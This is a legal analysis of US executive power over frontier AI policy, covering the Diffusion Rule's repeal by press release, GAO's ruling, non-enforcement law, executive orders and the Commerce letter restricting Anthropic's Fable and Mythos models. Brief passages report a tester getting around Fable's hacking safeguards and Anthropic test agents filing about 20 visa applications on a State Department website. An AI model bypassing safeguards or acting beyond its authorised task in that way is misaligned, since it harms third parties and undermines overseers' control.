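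The replacement took much longer than anyone had suggested. In July 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration was still working on it. Some senators asked him to keep at least the rule's security requirements for overseas data centres, which they called an "important backstop" against moving America's AI advantage abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

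On 26 February 2026 BIS finally sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to OIRA. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that OIRA announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 March. The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as a partial repeal combined with a "more streamlined framework" for exporting AI technology. Because the project combined the two, any disagreement about the new framework also held up the repeal of the old one.

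The repeal came in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which the agency describes as formalising the rescission it announced in May 2025. The rule removed the country tiers, the licence exception for small orders and the control on model weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule covering advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The United States therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for the weights of frontier models.

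### Why a press release counted as a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether Commerce should have submitted its press release under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). GAO answered in decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026, treating the planned repeal and the instruction not to enforce as separate actions.

Commerce had only said that it intended to repeal the rule. Its lawyers told GAO that they had started the repeal but not finished it, and that the rule would stay in the Code until they did. GAO agreed that the plan was not yet a final action for Congress to review. The decision cites the APA's notice-and-comment section for the remaining steps, which is odd, because Congress exempted export controls from that section. Commerce could therefore have repealed the rule just by publishing another one, but it had not, so GAO's conclusion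 still seems right.

The order to staff was already complete. GAO checked it against each part of the CRA's definition of a rule, most of which comes from the APA. Commerce is an agency, and it was using its own statutory powers, even though Congress gives the underlying authority over exports to the president. The order applied to everyone subject to the rule and governed future conduct. It also changed policy, since Commerce had decided in advance not to use its enforcement powers.

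Commerce replied that its instruction was not final, relying on a test that courts use to decide whether a company can sue. GAO thought this was the wrong test for deciding what Congress may review. It also noted that Commerce had not asked for comments or described any further step that might change the instruction. By contrast, GAO had found in 2024 that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute was still collecting comments and planned to revise it.

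The CRA exempts rules aimed at particular companies, rules about an agency's own management or staff, and procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. Commerce had its best chance with the procedural exemption, since it had told its own staff how to do their jobs. GAO compared the case with several of its earlier decisions:

| Agency action | What it changed | Subject to the CRA? |
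|---|---|---|
| Justice Department "zero tolerance" memo on illegal entry | How prosecutors used their resources; the offence stayed the same | No |
| End of a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico | Where migrants waited; the law on admission stayed the same | No |
| Twelve-month grace period on student loans | When penalties began; payments stayed due and interest accrued | No |
| Credit union regulator's withdrawal of a duty to report overdraft income | Whether credit unions had to disclose it | Yes |
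| Commerce's press release on AI chips | Whether exporters had to follow the rule in practice | Yes |

The student loan case is the hardest to distinguish from the chip rule, because the legal duty formally survived in both. But the Education Department told borrowers who could pay to keep paying, and the penalties were due to return. Commerce was acting as if it had already repealed the chip rule. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had only adjusted an internal procedure.

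Under the CRA, a rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it to Congress, so in GAO's view the non-enforcement policy had no legal effect. GAO's opinion changed very little in practice, and Commerce continued as before. GAO cannot order an agency to do anything, and the CRA bars courts from reviewing actions or omissions under it, which most judges have read as preventing lawsuits over a failure to submit. Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or said whether it would.

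### What Congress could do

The CRA lets Congress reject a rule without getting stuck in the Senate's usual delays. The procedure works like this:

1. The agency sends the rule and a short report to both houses and to the head of GAO.
2. Members have about 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval.
3. If a Senate committee doesn't act within 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of it. Opponents cannot filibuster, so a simple majority is enough. The House has no similar fast track, and its leaders can usually prevent a vote.
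4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.
5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void, as if it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

Congress can still review a rule if an agency tries to avoid the process by not submitting it. When GAO concludes that an agency document is a rule, a senator can have the opinion printed in the Congressional Record, and the Senate treats the printing as the start of the review period. In 2018 Congress used this procedure to strike down a bulletin on car loans that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued five years earlier.

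Warren had the chip decision printed on 18 May 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). No resolution against the press release seems to have followed. Democrats had more than the 30 senators they needed to force one onto the floor, but Republicans then controlled both houses and Trump could have vetoed it. A successful resolution would have voided the instruction to staff, but Congress would still have needed other tools, such as hearings and control of the budget, to make officials investigate anyone.

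The CRA is mainly useful just after the White House changes parties, when a new president is willing to sign resolutions against his predecessor's rules. In early 2025 Republicans could have used it against the Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had issued late enough for the new Congress to overturn, but they never enacted a resolution. A resolution would also have banned Commerce from reissuing a similar rule, which might have made it risky to replace the scheme.

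The ban is also a problem for Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026. Because BIS issued its new chip rule so late in the year, the incoming Congress will probably get a fresh period to review it. But a CRA resolution rejects a whole rule, so disapproving this one would remove the control on renting computing power to Chinese companies and, in principle, put the Diffusion Rule back in force. Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. They would have a better chance of changing chip policy through the annual defence bill, where some Republicans support tighter limits.

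### When is it unlawful not to enforce a rule?

The main case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, arguing that the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action under the Administrative Procedure Act.

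Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where its money and staff will do the most good. He added that when an agency does nothing, it usually isn't coercing anyone, and there is no formal decision for a court to examine. He also compared the choice not to act to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which courts have long left to the executive.

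A statute can rebut the presumption by telling the agency when it must act. In a footnote, Rehnquist also left open whether courts could review an agency's general policy if it was so extreme that it amounted to an "abdication of its statutory responsibilities", but he hinted that they might. His example was *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit ordered the federal government to act on racially segregated schools and colleges that it was still funding.

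Commerce's instruction looks much more like a general policy than a decision about a single case. The D.C. Circuit has suggested that such policies are easier to review because the agency has stated its position and a judge can test the reasoning. But the instruction probably would not count as abdication. Congress told the executive to control sensitive exports without requiring worldwide tiers or a licence for model weights, and BIS was still enforcing its other controls. It fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million in July 2025 and Applied Materials about $252 million in February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

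A challenger would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that two states could not sue over federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the answer might be different if the executive wholly abandoned its duty to make arrests or bring prosecutions. An arms control group that disliked the chip policy would have had trouble showing that it was injured, but an American company that lost business to an unlicensed exporter might have had a stronger case.

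The president's constitutional duty to see the laws faithfully executed applies even when nobody can sue. Defenders of non-enforcement argue that a president must set priorities and that spending money on a rule he plans to repeal is wasteful. Critics answer that choosing which violations to pursue is different from suspending the law for everyone. In *Kendall v. United States*, the 1838 case about the mail contractors, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that this duty "implies a power to forbid their execution".

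A 2014 Justice Department opinion on immigration tried to define when an agency may choose not to enforce the law. The department's lawyers accepted that an agency could set priorities based on its resources and expertise, but thought it could not use those priorities to rewrite the law to suit its own policy, and should normally leave room for decisions in individual cases. Commerce's press release does badly by this standard, because Commerce thought the chip rule was a mistake and stopped enforcing it against every exporter at once. But the policy it overrode came from BIS, not Congress, and an order to ignore a statute would be much harder to justify.

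### Why export controls are different

For an ordinary rule, a challenger might have a better argument than abdication. In *Clean Air Council*, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA's methane rule bound EPA until the agency properly changed it. A company or campaign group could argue that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule amounts to a repeal without notice and comment. *Heckler* would still be an obstacle, but a court could at least ask whether the agency was choosing which cases to pursue or changing the rule.

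That argument does not work for export controls. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted the executive's functions under the Act from the APA's main rulemaking and judicial review sections. BIS doesn't have to ask for comments before changing a rule or wait 30 days before applying it. Nobody can use the APA to challenge its rules as arbitrary or to argue that it has abdicated its duty. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims, and courts sometimes hear arguments that an official has plainly gone beyond a statute, but these cases are difficult to win.

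Congress had understandable reasons for this exemption. Export controls are part of foreign policy, and some of the evidence behind them is secret. If BIS announced a new chip restriction months in advance, buyers in China could stock up before it took effect. But the exemption also covers relaxing a control, which is rarely as urgent.

Exporters usually cannot rely on private lawsuits to keep a rule in force. Under the Clean Air Act, citizens can sue a polluter if the government fails to act, so a company that ignores a rule risks a lawsuit even if EPA says it won't enforce the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no comparable provision, so BIS could put the Diffusion Rule on hold almost by itself.

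The exemption does not apply to the CRA, which is in a separate chapter of federal law. The CRA therefore gave Warren one of the few formal ways to object to the press release.

### Speed and the cost to exporters

Commerce's approach was easiest to defend in the week it acted. Companies were about to take on expensive duties that the new administration did not intend to keep. Trump was visiting Middle Eastern countries whose access to chips the rule would have limited. By issuing a press release, Commerce quickly let everyone know they could stop preparing and gave officials time to work out a new policy.

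But BIS can act nearly as fast when it follows the formal route. In September 2025 it repealed most of Biden's export rule on civilian firearms. On 13 January 2026 it announced a new licensing policy for sales of some Nvidia and AMD chips to China, which took effect two days later when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register. BIS could not have had a full replacement for the Diffusion Rule ready by May 2025, but it could have published a short suspension.

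BIS did that a few months later with its "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. During trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, a period of one year, by publishing a final rule in the Federal Register. Companies could read in the official text what applied to them and until when. BIS also submitted the suspension to Congress. In March 2026 Warren and other senators introduced a resolution to overturn it, *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), which reached the Senate calendar. The resolution evidently did not become law, because PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists an extension of the suspension. Still, after this episode, an administration that wants to avoid a fight in Congress may prefer to announce such changes by press release.

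Exporters of AI chips got much less certainty. Suppose a company shipped $50 million of chips to a Tier 2 country in June 2025 without the licence the Diffusion Rule required. BIS can fine an exporter up to twice the value of the transaction, as it did with Applied Materials, so the company could face a $100 million penalty. Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case, which in this example would give it until June 2030, well over a year into the next president's term. The November 2026 repeal changed the law for later shipments, but it does not clearly erase violations committed while the rule was in force.

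The problem could spread beyond the original seller. A provision called General Prohibition 10 bars companies from selling, financing, servicing or otherwise dealing with goods they know someone exported illegally. A data centre operator or a bank would therefore have to think about how the chips had arrived.

The exporter would have a good defence. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer on trial for polluting a river could argue that the government's regulations had misled it into thinking its conduct was legal. A judge would probably be sympathetic to an exporter that had relied on the press release, and few future officials would want to bring the case. The exporter would still have to pay lawyers and disclose the risk to investors or buyers.

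An administration can give companies a firmer assurance than a press release. When Trump declined to enforce the 2024 law against TikTok, his attorney general wrote to Apple, Google and others, giving up the government's claims against them for continuing to carry the app. No court has settled whether such a letter binds a later administration. Commerce's press release contained no comparable promise.

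Exporters who ignored the Diffusion Rule also had to work out which older requirements still applied, because the rule had rewritten parts of the Code. Morrison Foerster found the status of provisions that had merely put earlier BIS guidance into the Code unclear. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. The guidance confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

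The November rule gave exporters another reason to be wary of informal assurances. Despite its old advice on renting out computing power, BIS now maintains that an existing control has always required a licence to ship chips to a data centre if a Chinese company would be the main remote user. According to the rule, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), companies that read the control more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider BIS's account of the old law contestable. But even without a change of president, an exporter who followed BIS's published advice now has to decide whether to report itself to BIS.

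## How far can a president set frontier AI policy by order alone?

Freezes, central review and non-enforcement apply to rules that agencies write. A president can also act directly by signing an executive order, which requires no public comment or vote. Between October 2023 and September 2026, Joe Biden and Donald Trump used orders to build, scrap and rebuild federal policy on frontier AI. They mostly told officials how to use powers that Congress had already granted.

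### What an order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him. He can use one to set priorities and deadlines, create a committee or decide what agencies buy. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, points out that an order is not a law passed by Congress and that a president generally can't use an order to override state law. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump did not claim to override them.

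A private company can ignore an order unless a statute backs it. AI developers had to answer the survey Commerce sent them under Biden's order because the Defense Production Act makes wilful refusal a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump's naming order, Executive Order 14434, binds only officials and does not require them to change existing regulations or contracts. Trump also gave them 60 days to draft a statutory definition of "super intelligence", but Congress does not have to adopt it.

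### Jackson's three categories

When someone challenges a president's order, courts usually start from *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel case. Harry Truman had seized the mills during the Korean War to head off a strike. He relied on no statute, and five years earlier Congress had rejected giving presidents this kind of seizure power. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority but wrote separately to explain how a president's power varies with what Congress has done. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls his concurrence the most influential part of the case.

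| What Congress has done | The president's power | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its maximum | Requiring a licence to export AI chips |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain; Jackson called this "a zone of twilight" | Ordering American developers to pause training, with no statute behind the order |
| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its lowest | Using sanctions to keep foreigners from published AI research, which Congress exempted |

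The uncertain middle category matters most for a pause. In Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Jackson writes that a president may sometimes be able to act because Congress has not, and that the result will probably depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on legal theory. A judge might be more patient with a two-day pause while a model was attacking power stations than with an open-ended one. But without a statute, an order to stop training would probably fail, because it too would take control of how companies use their own property, and Truman lost even in the middle of a war.

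Congress could weaken the president's position by voting down the bills that would let an official halt a dangerous AI system. A president who then halted one by order would be close to Truman's position when he seized the steel mills. A stalled bill would be much weaker evidence that Congress opposes the power, since most bills stall.

The two sides rarely agree on which category applies, because the government can nearly always find a statute that might cover what it wants to do.

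### Biden's order and its removal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duty applied only to companies building especially large, widely applicable models, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains. Commerce tried to make that duty permanent with a rule it proposed in 2024. Most of the order assigned work to agencies and placed no requirements on companies.

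Critics thought even the reporting duty went too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the duty strained the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense", and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and production crises. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* concludes that Congress in the 1950s almost certainly did not mean to give presidents licensing power over new technologies.

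The licensing objection doesn't apply to Biden's order, which required no licenses. Mercatus has a stronger argument, but in the Defense Production Act Congress gave the government broader power to gather information than to direct production, since the government has to study an industry before it knows whether there is a shortage. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

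Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He needed it because revoking an order cancels the instruction and leaves in place whatever agencies have already done to carry it out. Under section 5, which CustomsMobile reproduces among the notes to the US Code, the clean-up had several steps:

1. Three White House advisers, working with agency heads, reviewed all the "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order.
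2. They identified those that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.
3. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind these actions, or propose doing so.
4. Where that would take time, agencies had to grant every exemption the existing text allowed.

Agencies had to do all this "consistent with applicable law", so a finished reporting rule would still have needed a lawful repeal. Internal policy was much easier to change. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the office issued replacements in April 2025.

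Trump initially kept Biden's separate order on AI data centres, Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office. Trump replaced it with his own order in July 2025.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began work on an order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump feared the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

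He signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It kept many features of the draft, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that it cut the time for government review to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme that works like this:

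1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking and related tasks.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
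4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

The 30-day period comes before release to selected partners, so the public may wait longer. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could fall outside the scheme. Developers can't check their own models against a classified test, although agencies may share results "as appropriate".

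Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could coordinate the search for software flaws, and told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Most of these tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that agencies have completed the last action the order required, but calls the resulting framework secretive. Some developers cooperated early. In late June, one of Anthropic's competitors showed the government its next models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. The company called this a "short-term step", according to a Mondaq article by lawyers at Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

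The ban on licensing protects developers less than it seems to. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, so it does not limit other statutes. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Just Security observes that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without invoking a statute. The order did not invoke one, but the Commerce Department did ten days later.

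### The Fable letter

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).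 It couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

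On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The executive branch had therefore kept a frontier model from the general public for 18 days without a new statute, rule or executive order.

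Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs an export licence. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation aimed at exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The president's strongest argument concerns the model's weights, which are plausibly "technology" under the export rules. Letting a foreign employee handle them in California can count as an export to that person's home country. Ordinary users send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that using software remotely is not an export. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close that gap.

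The government could respond that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers to many questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rule on exports to foreigners inside the United States does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That could support restricting dangerous answers, but it is a weak reason to stop a Canadian from using Fable to draft a contract.

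The letter was therefore probably too broad, but no court ruled on it. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit would have been hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted export controls from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic negotiated instead. A developer has good reasons to negotiate rather than wait for a ruling when it is losing revenue every hour and needs the same department's approval for its next model.

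Critics on both sides of politics thought the letter had changed the meaning of the June order. R Street, which favours free markets, called it the preclearance regime that Trump had disclaimed, with even less process. The Center for American Progress described the letter as an implicit threat to other developers. Both have a point, because a review is less voluntary if the government can shut down a model it dislikes, and cooperating with the review had not protected Fable.

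### Could another statute support a pause or a test?

Export control is the only one of the three likely statutes that an administration has used to take a frontier model away from the public. The table gives the probable answers for a future order aimed at an American developer.

| Statute | Compulsory pause | Compulsory test |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Foreign access, at least for a while; domestic training only indirectly | Possibly, as a condition of an export licence |
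| Defense Production Act | Probably not | Results of existing tests, arguably; new tests, doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings with foreigners, perhaps; domestic training, probably not | Possibly, as a condition of a licence for foreign dealings |

Export controls can interfere with domestic training because many AI researchers are foreign nationals. A developer that had to keep them away from its weights might have to stop work even if the letter did not mention training. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also exclude the people best able to fix the problem that worries the government.

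Congress wrote the Defense Production Act mainly to get industry to produce more. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Institute for Law & AI stresses that the legality depends on exactly what the government demands. An order to supply a product the company already sells is closer to what Congress had in mind than an order to build a new version without its safeguards.

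A pause would be even harder to justify under the Act. The president might try to reserve a developer's computing power for defence so that none was left for training, but a judge would probably be suspicious if the chips then sat idle. The Act's power to gather information is more useful for testing. A president could demand the results of tests a company has already run, as Biden did, but requiring the company to run new ones is harder to describe as gathering information.

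The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of transactions. But the threat behind the emergency has to come mostly from abroad, and the transaction has to involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An American company training a model in Texas for American customers does not obviously meet either condition. A government lawyer might cite the company's foreign investors as the foreign interest, but shareholders normally own shares, not the company's computers or models.

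In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled on a much bolder use of the Act. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from all trading partners. The Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on its power to "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax.

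That holding would not defeat an order denying foreigners access to an AI model, because IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. Roberts also wrote that the government must show clear authority from Congress for a power this important, even under an emergency statute. He quoted Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part, so there is no majority yet for requiring clearer authority before a president can use an emergency statute against AI. Elena Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and three justices dissented.

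IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Harvard essay describes the Act as an even weaker basis for the Fable restrictions than export control. A future administration that wants to repeat those restrictions will probably send another letter from Commerce.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came three months after Commerce lifted the controls. It is one page long, and according to Crowell & Moring's account the six companies agreed to four layers of protection:

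- internal controls on models in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that gain access to systems without permission
- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both

Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they have no legal force. The accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law. Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The new accord also creates a legal risk, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and private plaintiffs have already accused AI developers of illegally coordinating the pace of their work.

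On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials meant to coordinate federal policy and send him recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

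The task force cannot make binding rules, because no statute gives it any power. But its members can use the powers of their own agencies. If a company falsely claimed to have independent auditors, for example, Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deception.

Its leaders have used tougher language than the law supports. In October they told AI companies that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated", after test agents from Anthropic filed about 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. They also called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no explanation of how they would check compliance or punish anyone. On 16 October, federal agencies published ten incident practices, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes as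 voluntary.

In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton cites the visa incident as a reason to consider going further, with mandatory reporting. If Trump wanted to require reporting without waiting for Congress, the most obvious legal basis would be the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, which Biden used in the order Trump revoked.

In November the Force switched from threats to incentives. It had asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. An unnamed official said that agencies' existing standards might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing what they know.

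Reports differ on who would receive liability relief. Bloomberg focuses on AI developers that report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* likewise links the relief to banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure. Given these differences, a developer whose own agent hacked someone could not safely count on leniency.

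The Force can offer only non-enforcement by federal agencies, and it can't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026, and only Congress can extend it.

Federal contracts also give the government influence over these companies. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and weapons, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the government's reasons and called the record "slim". But in September a federal appeals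 court upheld a parallel Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made under a different law. The other signatories had all seen that a company could lose federal business by disagreeing with the White House.

### Quick to sign, quick to revoke

Speed is the best argument for acting by order. New frontier models appear every few months, and ordinary rulemaking can take years. If the government learns that a public model can help anyone shut down a hospital, it needs to be able to act that day.

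But a successor can revoke an order just as fast. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, and his data centre order lasted about six. A company that expects the policy to change with the president has little reason to spend heavily on complying with it, so an order may have less effect than a weaker rule that companies expect to last.

A president can also depart from his own order without revoking it. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Trump promised a voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department imposed controls on a model with hacking abilities. This suits a president who wants to keep his options open, but developers have no standard they can rely on, and the public can't be sure that the next dangerous model will be treated the same way. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

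Executive orders tend to be short-lived, but those issued under emergency powers can last for decades. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including one declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An AI order under IEEPA could easily outlast the danger that justified it.

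The longest-lasting part of an order is often the organisation it leaves behind. Within days of Biden's order, Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. Trump's administration kept the institute but renamed it and changed its priorities, and its apparent successor helped write the October 2026 incident practices. A new president can easily revoke an order, but would have more reason to hesitate before dismissing staff who know how to test frontier models.

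Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to provide standards and a process. A few days before the Fable letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Trump could have put both the blocking power and the safeguards in an order, but only a statute could make the safeguards bind him.

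## When will courts block a new, rewritten or delayed rule?

Most disputes over executive power in AI policy have ended before a judge could rule on them. Anthropic negotiated over the Fable letter, and Biden's reporting duty ended with his order. But an agency that issues or repeals a binding rule has to expect a lawsuit. The judge will usually ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used and whether the agency explained its decision properly. On either ground, a court can block an ambitious new AI rule or a hasty repeal.

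### Did Congress grant the power?

In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), a case brought by herring fishermen who objected to a rule making them pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute let the fisheries agency require observers but did not make clear who should pay for them in the herring fishery. Judges now decide such questions themselves, though Chief Justice Roberts wrote that they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

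Congress can still leave a choice to an agency by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The judge then decides how far that choice extends and whether the agency stayed within those limits. Early figures from Dobkin and colleagues suggest that the government has been winning about half of its disputes over statutory meaning, compared with about 70 per cent under *Chevron*.

This is a serious problem for agencies that want to regulate frontier AI under old statutes. Under *Chevron*, Commerce could have defended its 2024 reporting proposal with just a plausible argument that collecting safety test results was a way to study the defence industry. Now it would have to convince a judge that this was the best reading of the Defense Production Act.

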